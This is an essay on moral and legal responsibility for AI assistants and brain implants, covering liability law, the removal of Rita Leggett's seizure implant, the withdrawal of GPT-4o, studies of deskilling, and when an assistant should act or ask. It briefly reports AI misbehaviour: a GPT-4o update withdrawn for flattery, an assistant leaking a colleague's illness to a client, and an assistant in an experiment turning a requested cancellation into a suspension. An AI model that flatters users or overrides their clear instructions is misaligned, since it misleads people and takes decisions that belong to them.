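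Small shifts in blame can be expensive, because where the rule of contributory negligence applies, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if companies or users deploy generative AI without reasonable care, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from any one of them. That would protect victims when one defendant can't pay, though a user with savings might then have to pay for a company's mistake and try to get the money back.

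### The law in December 2026

Companies have had little success arguing that a chatbot is responsible for itself. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for what it published there. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

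A provider isn't always liable for an assistant's false statement. In 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), however, thought companies used such disclaimers to deflect blame. Omar's case would be stronger than Walters's, because the client believed the message and acted on it.

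The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help Omar recover income from the project. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has a comparable strict rule for AI products.

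Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, that they could have foreseen it, or that they should pay the whole amount. The law therefore blocks a legal version of Matthias's gap without making anyone automatically liable. As a user, the project manager couldn't rely on this defence either.

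Under a new Colorado law on automated decisions, when such a decision leads to a claim of unlawful discrimination, courts will divide fault between the tool's developer and the company using it according to how much each contributed. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Finnegan adds that developers won't be liable for uses they didn't intend, and that a party can't use a contract to shift the cost of its own violations to someone else.

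### Three versions of the message about Omar

The causes of Omar's loss stay much the same whatever the project manager knew. Her moral responsibility doesn't. Leaving aside what regulators should demand of providers beforehand, suppose the story went in one of these ways:

| Version | What she knew | What she could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprise | The provider had told her that replies would use only work files | Nothing, since the message went out at once |
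| Warning | Two weeks earlier, the assistant had told another client about a colleague's illness | Not this message, but she could have withdrawn the permission |
| Pause | She read the full draft on her phone | This message, for ten minutes |

In the surprise version, nearly all the blame belongs to the provider, which gave her a false description of its product. She was responsible for granting the permission, but that was reasonable, and worrying about a colleague over breakfast was not negligent. She should still correct the message and apologise to Omar, because it went out in her name and the client will believe her. Omar might sue her employer, since the assistant was doing the firm's work, and the firm could then try to recover the money from the provider.

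The warning makes her much more responsible. She is now like the patient who sees a red light and climbs the ladder, because she knew what kind of thing might happen and left the permission in place. The provider is no less to blame than before, especially if other users had reported similar messages. Shares of damages have to add up to 100%, but two people can each be fully to blame morally for the same harm. If she had reported the earlier message and the provider had assured her that it had fixed the problem, most of her responsibility would disappear again.

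If the user read the draft and let the assistant send it, she is about as much to blame as if she had sent it herself. She only failed to stop the message, but she knew what it said and could have stopped it with one tap. The provider is still responsible for a system that drafted such a message.

If the draft had appeared while she was giving a presentation with her phone in her bag, she could have stopped the message only in theory, and her position would be close to the one in the surprise version. The same is true, to a lesser extent, if the assistant shows her sixty drafts a day and fifty-nine of them are about delivery dates. A provider could then point out that she had ten minutes to cancel each one.

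## What happens when an implant or an assistant is taken away?

Suppose the project manager's employer bans her assistant after the message about Omar. Within a week she is forgetting appointments, as she did before she had it. Letters to clients, which she used to write in ten minutes, now take her half an hour. She also misses talking to it in the evenings, though she doesn't mention this to her husband. She has suffered three different losses:

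- **An old problem returns.** The assistant was making up for a difficulty, and without it she is back where she started.
- **An ability has faded.** She did less for herself while she had help, and can now do less than before she had it.
- **Something she felt was part of herself is gone.** This can hurt even if she manages perfectly well.

No one can tell a returning problem from a faded ability without knowing what she could do before she had the assistant. Suppose she forgot five appointments a month before she had it, one a month with it, and eight a month after the ban. Five of the eight are her old problem, and the other three are new. Her employer sees only the rise from one to eight, so he can't tell how many are new.

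### A man who switched off his stimulator

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) provides an unusually clear example of symptoms returning when an implant is switched off. O'Rawe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment*, describe a 37-year-old American veteran who had once tapped on his computer keyboard almost nonstop for five days to keep his family from harm. Surgeons implanted a stimulator in January 2011, and he improved over the following months as a psychiatrist raised the voltage. When the battery began to run low in December, he became anxious and switched the stimulator off to save what was left. He relapsed completely within 24 hours, then recovered after switching it back on.

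The next month, surgeons gave him a rechargeable battery. His symptoms still got worse within hours whenever it ran down, but now he could recharge it. In a little over two years, his score on the standard 40-point OCD scale fell from about 38 to about 25. He took up exercise, lost 50 pounds and started volunteering.

O'Rawe and colleagues treat the relapses as further evidence that the stimulation works for him. That is reasonable, although he knew he had switched the stimulator off and was already worried about the battery, so fear may have contributed to the first relapse. Switching it off without telling him would have been a stricter test, but that would be hard to justify with someone who had attempted suicide at least three times. He relapsed to the state he had been in before treatment, not a worse one. The stimulation had held his illness back without curing it, and there is no sign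 that it had weakened his ability to cope.

### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett couldn't switch her device back on. She had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. Once, after falling on some stairs, she woke in hospital days later with her jaw so badly broken that surgeons had to rebuild it with a piece of her rib. In November 2010, aged 49, she became one of the fifteen Australians who received the seizure-warning implant. Her first warning came while she was at the hairdresser's, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article based partly on interviews with her. She had about fifteen minutes to get home and into bed.

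Later she took a dose of medicine whenever the red light came on. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she went from about three seizures a month to none during the two-year trial. She was luckier than most, since the implant was remarkably effective for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. She tried online dating and married a man who had been driving hundreds of miles to see her. On her wedding day she left the external unit off because it didn't go with her dress.

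NeuroVista, which made the implant, spent about $70 million on the technology and the trial, then ran out of investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. "I would've done anything to keep it," she said later. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. The team let her keep it for as long as possible, and she was the last participant to give hers up.

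Her seizures came back. She cried over her lost independence and felt she had left something behind. Nobody offered her counselling. When Frederic Gilbert rang her in 2015 about his interviews with the trial's patients, she was eager to talk because no one else had asked.

Leggett had lost both her protection from seizures and something that, in her words, "was a part of me". By the time of the New Yorker interview she no longer had seizures, and today she takes a pill when she gets a "flip-floppy" feeling inside. But she wept when the reporter asked about the device, six years after its removal, so her grief can't have been only about the seizures.

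Leggett is very probably Patient 6, who said the device "became me". Gilbert and colleagues identify their patients only by number, but several of Patient 6's remarks appear almost word for word in Leggett's published interviews, including one about making good decisions, "not bad decisions". Leggett was also the sixth and last person Gilbert reached.

Hannah Galvin, another participant, was very relieved when surgeons removed her implant. She had resisted her diagnosis since she was sixteen, and the warning light flashed constantly. The warnings were correct, since she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day without knowing it. Her story matches Patient 3's about as closely as Leggett's matches Patient 6's.

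There is little research on removal, and nobody knows how many patients feel as Leggett did and how many as Galvin did. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 publications, mentions a patient who was confused, disoriented and anxious after losing a seizure implant, and others who felt detached from themselves.

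### Did the removal end a person?

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draw on interviews with Leggett over six years. They claim that she lost much more than a useful device. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The implant gave Leggett capacities she had never had, such as planning her day and trusting her own decisions.
2. With these capacities she became a new person, whom she and the device had formed together.
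3. The removal took the capacities away, and so ended that person.
4. The company overrode her objections, and so treated the new person as less than a full legal person.

In their words, the removal "robbed" her of her new capacities. Marcello Ienca told MIT Technology Review that if an implant can become part of someone's self, only medical necessity could justify removing it without consent. He compared such a removal to taking an organ.

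It is hard to believe that a person literally ended when Leggett's implant was removed in 2013. Afterwards she remembered living with the device, wept for it and wanted it back, and she was still married to the man she had met while she had it. If the person with the implant had ceased to exist, Leggett would have been mourning somebody else. People who lose their sight or their profession also say they are no longer who they were, and others can take this seriously without concluding that there were two people. On Postan's view of identity as a story, Leggett's story changed sharply twice but remained hers. The interviews began about two years after the removal, so her account of life with the implant relies on memory, and grief may have made that life look better than it was.

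But she could have suffered a grave harm without anyone ceasing to exist. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, consider whether her implant was part of her mind or an external support for a mind that was in her brain. They argue that the first description fits her view of herself better and gives the trial's sponsors stricter duties. They conclude that the sponsors should have kept the implant working whichever description is right.

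There are two main arguments for removing the implant. The first is that people who join such trials often agree in writing to have the device removed at the end. The second is that an implant nobody maintains is dangerous. Leggett's battery was built to last three years. A lead might break or the wound become infected, and NeuroVista would no longer be there to help. A warning device can also do harm by failing without the user noticing. Leggett had started to drive, and if a worn lead had weakened the signal, she might have seen no red light and concluded that it was safe to get into the car.

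The danger of keeping an unsupported implant is a strong reason to remove it, and it probably justified her surgeons' decision, but it doesn't show that she agreed freely. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, point out that sponsors have no legal duty to maintain an implant after a trial unless the trial agreement includes one, which it usually doesn't. If she had refused the operation, she would have faced the risks alone, so the loss of support put pressure on her to agree.

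### Does earlier consent settle the matter?

Zhao and Lin, two legal scholars in China, examine the argument from the signed form in *Consent in flux*. They separate two questions. Was the consent valid when the patient gave it? And does it still have authority over removal once she has lived with the device? They think the answer can be yes to the first and no to the second. This happens when three conditions hold together:

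1. She agreed to a later removal when she had no way of knowing what living with the device would be like.
2. Living with it changed her, so that her preferences, values or identity now differ in ways that matter morally.
3. Enforcing the old agreement would do her a harm that she couldn't have fully appreciated when she signed.

Childbirth, serious illness and a mastectomy can also change people in ways they couldn't have foreseen. Zhao and Lin accept this, but say some implants are different because they combine three features. The device connects directly to the brain, the patient depends on it, and she experiences it as part of how she acts, so removing it would cut off part of her agency. The argument therefore doesn't cover a cap of electrodes, a short experiment, or an implant that still feels foreign, as Galvin's did.

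The case of the Dutch Parkinson's patient supports them, since he chose after living both with and without stimulation. By the same reasoning, Leggett's later wish was better informed, because she knew only life without a warning device when she joined the trial, and by 2013 she had lived with one too.

A critic could reply that people are allowed to bind their future selves, for example with a written statement about medical treatment. Zhao and Lin answer that doctors generally don't enforce such a statement against a competent patient who has changed her mind. They claim only that a change of mind after implantation is no evidence of impaired judgment, not that the later self is wiser.

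They propose three reforms:

- **Repeated consent.** Researchers would ask the patient again once she can control the device reliably, once it affects her daily life, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep or lose it.
- **Continuing review.** An ethics committee would keep checking how she is, how much she depends on the device, and whether anyone could go on supporting it.
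- **Separate decisions about the study and the device.** She could leave the research and keep the implant. If it had become part of her agency, keeping it would be the default unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors couldn't manage.

The proposals are aimed first at China, which approved an invasive BCI for clinical use in March 2026. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing one but has no matching arrangement for leaving one in. Zhao and Lin fear that this makes removal the normal outcome. They also cite interviews with 44 researchers and patients, which showed no clear standard for what should happen to experimental implants after a trial.

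The reforms probably wouldn't have saved Leggett's implant. Under the proposed procedure, a committee considers how far the device has become part of the patient, whether keeping it is safe, what the patient wants, and whether anyone will replace batteries, update software and watch for complications. Leggett's implant would have counted as part of her, and her wishes were clear. But nobody was left to maintain it, and the procedure allows removal when support isn't feasible. She would have had counselling, though, and someone would have acknowledged what she was losing. The reforms offer more protection to a patient whose research team simply wants to close a study.

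The procedure also counts patients blaming themselves for the device's errors as one sign of integration, which can be misleading. Among the BCI users in Kögel's interviews, Nicole called the robotic arm her own but usually blamed the technical team for errors, while Walter blamed himself even though he wore a removable cap. A committee that relied on self-blame could have misjudged how integrated both of them were with their devices.

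The argument is harder to apply to stimulators, because the wish to keep one may be an effect of the stimulation, as with the Amsterdam patients who enjoyed their hypomania. Leggett's implant only recorded and warned, so nobody had reason to suspect that it had produced her wish to keep it. The New Yorker article describes a woman in a trial of DBS for depression who felt detached from herself after surgery and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought it hadn't yet had a chance to help her. They told her she wasn't competent to decide, though her long emails seemed perfectly rational to Gilbert. Zhao and Lin would give substantial weight to the wishes of a competent patient, but she and her doctors disagreed about whether she was competent.

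### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, users began protesting on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

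Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. The following January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It also gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, which it did on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that newer models now offered warmer styles, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

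In a service with 100 million users, that share would be 100,000 people. If OpenAI counted everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who don't pay and couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. GPT-5.1, one of the replacements that OpenAI said users' feedback had shaped, was also removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date as 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o was removed.

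In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to".

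Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. The evidence is an association, in users' posts, between protesting the loss of a choice and using the language of rights. This can't show that one caused the other, and the two are close in meaning anyway, since complaining that OpenAI has taken away a choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and sorted them with a small AI model. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of what had developed over long use, because they found the replacements inadequate, and because they thought OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. Wu concludes that a technically newer model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for the person using it. This is plausible, since someone who has spent a year learning to get good work out of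 one model may have to start again with the next.

Neither study can show how common these reactions were. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. People on social media also write for effect. But the posts are decent evidence of the kinds of loss people felt.

Most of the emotional posts describe GPT-4o as a companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the old model to "a friend of my heart". Leggett also sometimes called her implant a partner, but she said it was part of her and that she made better decisions with it. Losing a friend, however painful, is different from losing a part of oneself. Some GPT-4o users may have lost something closer to what Leggett lost, for instance if they had come to do most of their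 thinking in conversation with the model, but posts on X are poor evidence of whether this happened.

Users who lose an assistant can also look for a substitute, whereas nobody else made an implant like Leggett's. Citing earlier research by Banks, Lai recounts that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

Users may be wrong about what has changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether later models were less empathetic and concluded that something else had changed. The users' grief could still be sincere. Users may also be attached to something bad for them. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. A company can have good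 reasons to retire a model people love, just as doctors can have good reasons to turn down a stimulator a patient enjoys.

A company can also take an assistant away while still listing it as an option. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had picked a specific model. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth might then get a different model when she most wanted GPT-4o.

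### What people can do without the assistant

None of these posts includes a measurement of what people could still do for themselves. To find out, researchers have to test people without the assistant, then compare those results with the same people's earlier results or with those of people who never had it.

Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of taking away an AI assistant with about 1,000 students in a Turkish high school, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes to practise maths with or without GPT-4, then gave everyone an exam without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without access, but 17% worse in the exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also cites these figures. Many of the students with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for the answers. Students in this group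 didn't think they had learned less.

A third group used a version with safeguards, which gave hints instead of full answers and followed instructions that teachers had helped to prepare. These students did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about the same in the exam. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm but didn't improve what students could do alone. It isn't certain that the hints made the difference, because the researchers also gave this version correct solutions. The ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so students who used it may have learned less partly because some of what they read was wrong. The experiment covered one school and a few sessions, with a model that is now very old.

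*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looked for the same effect outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems more suitable for handing to AI with less suitable ones, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. The scale makes this useful supporting evidence, but the study did not assign AI use at random, so other changes over those years could explain part of the result.

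These students failed to acquire an ability rather than losing one, so people who were already skilled provide better evidence on whether ability fades. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres, searching the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system was introduced, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648).

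That is six fewer patients in every hundred, though the true difference could plausibly be from about two to ten. If the doctors had become worse at spotting growths, some patients would have gone home with one that a doctor would have found a few months earlier. But the two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other changes, such as a heavier workload. The doctors also still had AI for other examinations, so they may have kept their skill but paid less attention on the days without it.

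Attention and effort can change quickly. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through twelve fraction problems with or without AI, then continued without it. The AI group solved more problems and gave up less than the comparison group while they had AI, but solved fewer and skipped more once it was gone. It is more likely that the remaining problems now seemed tedious than that people had forgotten how to do fractions over the course of twelve problems.

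The paper points out a flaw in its first experiment. The researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by submitting the AI's answers. That group may therefore have included weaker participants from the start. The second experiment addressed this problem. Across three experiments, in maths and reading, people who lost AI help did worse and persisted less.

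So poor results after an assistant's removal can mean that people never learned the task, have become worse at it, or are trying less hard. The difference matters because someone who has lost patience may recover within a week, while a student who never learned algebra will need to be taught it. The school exam, the fraction problems and the Polish comparison all measured performance soon after people had used AI, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

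### Which losses do implants and assistants share?

| Loss | Implants | AI assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An old problem returns | Strong evidence in single cases: OCD within a day, Leggett's seizures | Likely for people who use one to make up for an illness or disability, but hardly studied |
| An ability has faded | Not shown in these cases | Some evidence in doctors, and better evidence that students fail to learn |
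| Part of the self is gone | Leggett, and perhaps a few others | Grief is well documented, but mostly for a companion |

The clearest similarity between the two technologies is that users grieved when they lost them. Leggett and the GPT-4o users missed something they had lived with every day, and they lost it because a company failed or decided to withdraw it. Only the implant cases include someone who plausibly lost part of herself, and that conclusion rests largely on one woman's account.

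Loss of ability has been observed only with assistants, probably because they often take over tasks that their users can already do, such as writing to clients. The veteran's stimulator did something he had never managed by himself, so he had no skill to lose. Where the device sits probably has little to do with it. When an assistant does something its user can't, removing it should look more like the veteran's relapse. If Bradford Smith lost his implant, he might have to go back to his eye tracker. If he lost only Grok, he could still type, but more slowly. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, would be in serious trouble without his notebook, and an assistant that did the same job would be just as hard to give up.

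Danaher advised people to keep up a skill if they were likely to lose access to the assistant that replaced it. The GPT-4o users had no notice the first time they lost access and about two weeks the second time, too little time to relearn much. A person who can switch to another assistant the same day may not need to worry. The advice matters more for a doctor whose AI system might fail during an examination.

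Help doesn't have to weaken the person who receives it. Leggett's red light signalled that a seizure was likely, but she had to take the medicine herself. Before the implant, her seizures had often left her too foggy to notice the warning signs. Now that the implant is gone, she recognises the feeling, sometimes asks her husband what he thinks, and usually takes the pill. Other things may have helped her too, and she would still like another implant. But she told the New Yorker that "what I've gained from it is valuable", and part of what she gained was the ability to recognise those signs without the device.

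## When should an assistant act, ask or leave the choice to the user?

Rita Leggett's implant left every dose of medicine to her judgment. Sarah's, which treats her depression, can stimulate her brain 300 times a day without her noticing. An AI assistant can work in either way, or it can stop and ask. Many people with implants don't want as much control as possible.

### How much control do patients want?

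In 2016 Klein and colleagues held focus groups with eight people and interviewed seven more, all with ordinary stimulators for depression or OCD. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that most would not have been comfortable with sole or primary control of the settings and preferred to leave them to their clinicians. Brown adds that several worried about "gaming" a closed-loop device. If it responded to sadness, someone could make themselves sad on purpose to get stimulation.

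Klein's participants were also uneasy about a device that ran itself. One already wondered "what's me and what's the depression, and what's the stimulator", and the group expected closed-loop devices to make such confusion worse. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, over half of whom had concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One researcher thought automatic changes to mood would trouble patients more than automatic control of a tremor, because mood is closer to their sense of who they are. Klein's participants had reasons to distrust both themselves and an algorithm. They trusted a clinician, but someone with a wristband has no clinician to turn to.

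Merner and colleagues followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after. Patients wanted less control of the stimulator once they had lived with it, although the researchers had expected them to want more. Among the 39 with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting full control fell from 49% to 31%, while the share who gave reasons for wanting none rose from 54% to 77%. (Some gave reasons for both.) Over the same months, patients came to feel more in control of their lives. Those who gained the most sense of control tended to lose more interest in controlling the device, though the link was modest.

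People can therefore let others choose a device's settings and still feel that they have gained control of what matters to them. But these patients had a team that asked how they felt and adjusted the stimulation in response, so their contentment doesn't justify hiding the controls from people without such a team.

Brown discusses Helmut Dubiel, a professor with Parkinson's disease whose case shows when direct control is worth having. Stimulation slurred Dubiel's speech so badly that he struggled to lecture. When a neurologist and a representative of the manufacturer switched it off, his voice returned at once. They gave him a handheld controller, and he could then choose between moving well and speaking clearly. No clinician could have made that choice for him in advance, because it depended on whether he was about to walk somewhere or give a talk.

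### Controlling a stimulator with brain signals

A handheld controller is awkward for someone whose hands shake. Essential tremor makes people shake mainly when they try to do something, such as lift a glass. The University of Washington's *Brain signals deliver first targeted treatment for world's most common movement disorder* (2017) describes three patients with the condition who received a strip of electrodes on the surface of the brain as well as the usual ones deep inside it. The stimulation came on when the strip picked up movement in the affected limb. University of Washington Magazine reports that this seemed to reduce tremor better than constant stimulation, with fewer side effects and longer battery life. *Closed‐Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Essential Tremor* (He, Baig and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system, tested in eight patients, that used the same electrodes for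 sensing and stimulating.

Patients trigger these systems only by moving or preparing to move, so someone who would rather put up with the tremor for a minute can't reach for a pen without switching the stimulation on. The Washington team therefore also tested deliberate control. With the stimulation off, two patients steered a cursor up or down by moving a hand or keeping it still. One hit 95% of the targets and the other 75%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The second man's accuracy fell to 63% when he only imagined moving his hand. Reliable control through imagined movement would be useful because a patient could adjust the stimulation while using the hand for something else. Some patients also felt a tingling only while the current was rising, so they might not know whether the device was on.

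Some people can learn to control the signal itself. *Neurofeedback as an emerging rehabilitation strategy for Parkinson's disease* describes patients who learned to weaken a brain rhythm linked to their symptoms. The median reduction was 31% in the last block of training. If a device stimulated whenever that rhythm was strong, the same skill would give them some control over the stimulation, or a way to game it. But the study tested only their control of the rhythm, not of any stimulation.

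It is uncertain whether such control would make patients feel better. In *Controlling our brains*, Brown, Thompson and colleagues (2016) interviewed one user of the Washington system to explore whether control by brain signals would relieve or worsen problems such as the estrangement some patients feel.

### The argument for control, and a car accident

Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, argue for deliberate control using an invented patient, Janet Parsons. She is a financial adviser with Parkinson's disease who can raise or lower her stimulation by thinking. Their argument runs roughly like this:

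1. Stimulation steadies Parsons's hands but impairs her speech.
2. Which of the two matters more changes during the day. In the middle of a presentation, she would rather shake than slur her words.
3. Parsons knows what she is trying to do at that moment, and an automatic device does not.
4. So she is better placed than the device to decide how much stimulation she needs.

One objection to leaving the choice to Parsons is that she will sometimes decide badly. In the story, she is driving her two grandsons with the stimulation high enough for her to steer safely but too high for her to speak well. The boys know this and compete to make the most annoying noise. She lowers the stimulation to tell them off, then sees debris in the road. The current takes several seconds to build up again, and before it does, she swerves into another car, breaking the driver's leg.

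Later she keeps the stimulation high at work to hide her tremor. The high stimulation makes her boastful and impatient with criticism, and she starts to take risks with her clients' money. She isn't worried, though her friends and colleagues are.

Preparation could make a mistake like the accident less likely. Brown and colleagues would have users practise in a clinic, control the device at home only once they are competent, and prove their competence again after any change to the device. Clinicians would also set upper and lower limits. Training helps much less with the trading. Each decision to keep the stimulation high impairs the judgment she needs for the next one, so somebody else has to be able to notice and step in.

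Full automation has its own risks. Brown and colleagues think that if Parsons couldn't predict when the device would change its output, she might have to behave as if she had no implant and give up driving. User control seems right for choices like Dubiel's, where the user can tell what each setting does and his judgment stays intact.

### A gate with five inputs

Parsons needs different amounts of help at different times of day. Nagarajan proposed a way to vary it in September 2026, under the name "Slow-Fast". A supervisory program, the gate, would choose how a BCI should help at each moment:

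*m* = π(*E*, *U*, *S*, *F*, *G*)

Here *m* is the mode of help, which can be fast, guarded or slow, and π is the rule that selects it. The rule has five inputs:

- ***E*, evidence:** how clearly the brain signal points to one intention.
- ***U*, uncertainty:** signs that the system may be wrong, for example because today's signals look unlike the ones it learned from.
- ***S*, stakes:** what a mistake would do to the person's safety, meaning or treatment.
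- ***F*, the user's state:** how tired she is, or how much effort she is making.
- ***G*, goals:** what the user or a clinician has said the help is for.

In fast mode, the system completes the word or smooths the movement without asking. In guarded mode, it might show ranked alternatives or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode, it asks explicitly, does nothing, or returns control to the user.

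The case of the woman who tried to say "I am now in pain" shows why the inputs should be separate. The combined score for "not" was 79%, which looks fairly safe, but her brain signal alone favoured "now", and the sentence was about pain. A gate that accounted for the conflict and the stakes would display both "I am now in pain" and "I am not in pain" and let her choose.

The gate is meant to prevent what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting. This happens when a system keeps adjusting its help to a user in a way that improves short-term performance but damages a lasting goal that someone specified beforehand. With *P* for the short-term measure, *D* for the lasting goal and Δ for the change in each, the condition is:

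Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*D* < 0

Suppose a speech BCI detects that its user accepts long completions quickly, so it offers more of them. After a month, she produces 35 words a minute, up from 20, but she says only 85% of the sentences are what she meant, down from 95%. (These numbers are invented.) If engineers had fixed the completions at that level from the start, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance, because the help would not have changed in response to her. A careful test on the first day could reveal over-assistance, but it would miss a system that gets worse as it adapts.

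Nagarajan reports no experiments testing this framework and gives no thresholds or weights for its five inputs. Fatigue, for example, would be hard to write into a rule. Nagarajan recommends fast help partly because it reduces fatigue, but also lists fatigue among the signs that should make a system more cautious. Both are sensible, since a tired person needs more help and is worse at checking it. The gate also relies on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, so a system that is confident but wrong will also choose the wrong mode.

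### Three requests

The same inputs can describe a user's request to an assistant. Evidence means how clearly the user has said what she wants, and the stakes include whether she can undo the result. Here are three requests from the project manager.

| | Book a table | Answer a grieving friend | Resign from a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Clear: four people, Friday at seven, the usual place | Clear that she wants to reply, but not what she wants to say | Clear: "Write my resignation and send it" |
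| Uncertainty | Low | High, since the assistant barely knows the friendship | She may think differently tomorrow |
| Stakes | Small, with free cancellation | A friendship, and she can't unsend the message | Her income, and hard to reverse |
| Her state | In a hurry | Sad and stuck for words | Furious, at eleven at night |
| Her goals | To save time | To be a good friend | Unknown |
| Mode | Fast | Slow: help her write | Slow: ask once, then do as she says |

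When a user asks an assistant to book a table, it should book it, tell her and offer a button to cancel. Asking whether she is sure would waste her time. But if the restaurant wants a $100 deposit or only has a table at 9:30, her instruction no longer covers the booking, and the assistant should ask.

The friend's mother has died. An assistant could write a graceful message in two seconds, and the project manager would probably approve it. But Danaher advised against handing over acts whose value lies in giving someone attention, and a condolence message is a clear example. The assistant could instead ask the project manager what she remembers about the mother, remind her of the funeral date, or correct her spelling. If she says she has been trying for an hour and needs a few lines to start from, the assistant should write them, because the friend is better off getting a message written with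 some help than hearing nothing.

The instruction to resign is clear, but she may not still want this in the morning. The assistant should write the letter she asked for, show it to her, and ask once whether to send it now or at nine. If she says now, the assistant should send it. If she had said last week that she loved her job, that would be a reason to ask, but it wouldn't entitle the assistant to turn the resignation into a request for leave, the way the assistant in Yang's experiment turned a cancellation into a suspension. If she had mentioned signing a contract with another firm, the assistant wouldn't need to ask at all.

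### What a question costs

Yang also measured what happens when an assistant asks before it acts. Participants in the investment experiment had decided to cancel and told the assistant to write the letter. In one group of about 60 people, it wrote the letter immediately, while in another group of about the same size, its first reply contained no letter, but it would write one if they repeated the instruction.

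| The assistant's first response | Sent a letter | Favoured suspension in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Questioned the decision | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it, citing their earlier reasons | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Openly opposed it | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The letters people sent followed their instructions, but merely offering an opinion cut the share who sent a letter by almost 28 percentage points, about as much as open opposition did.

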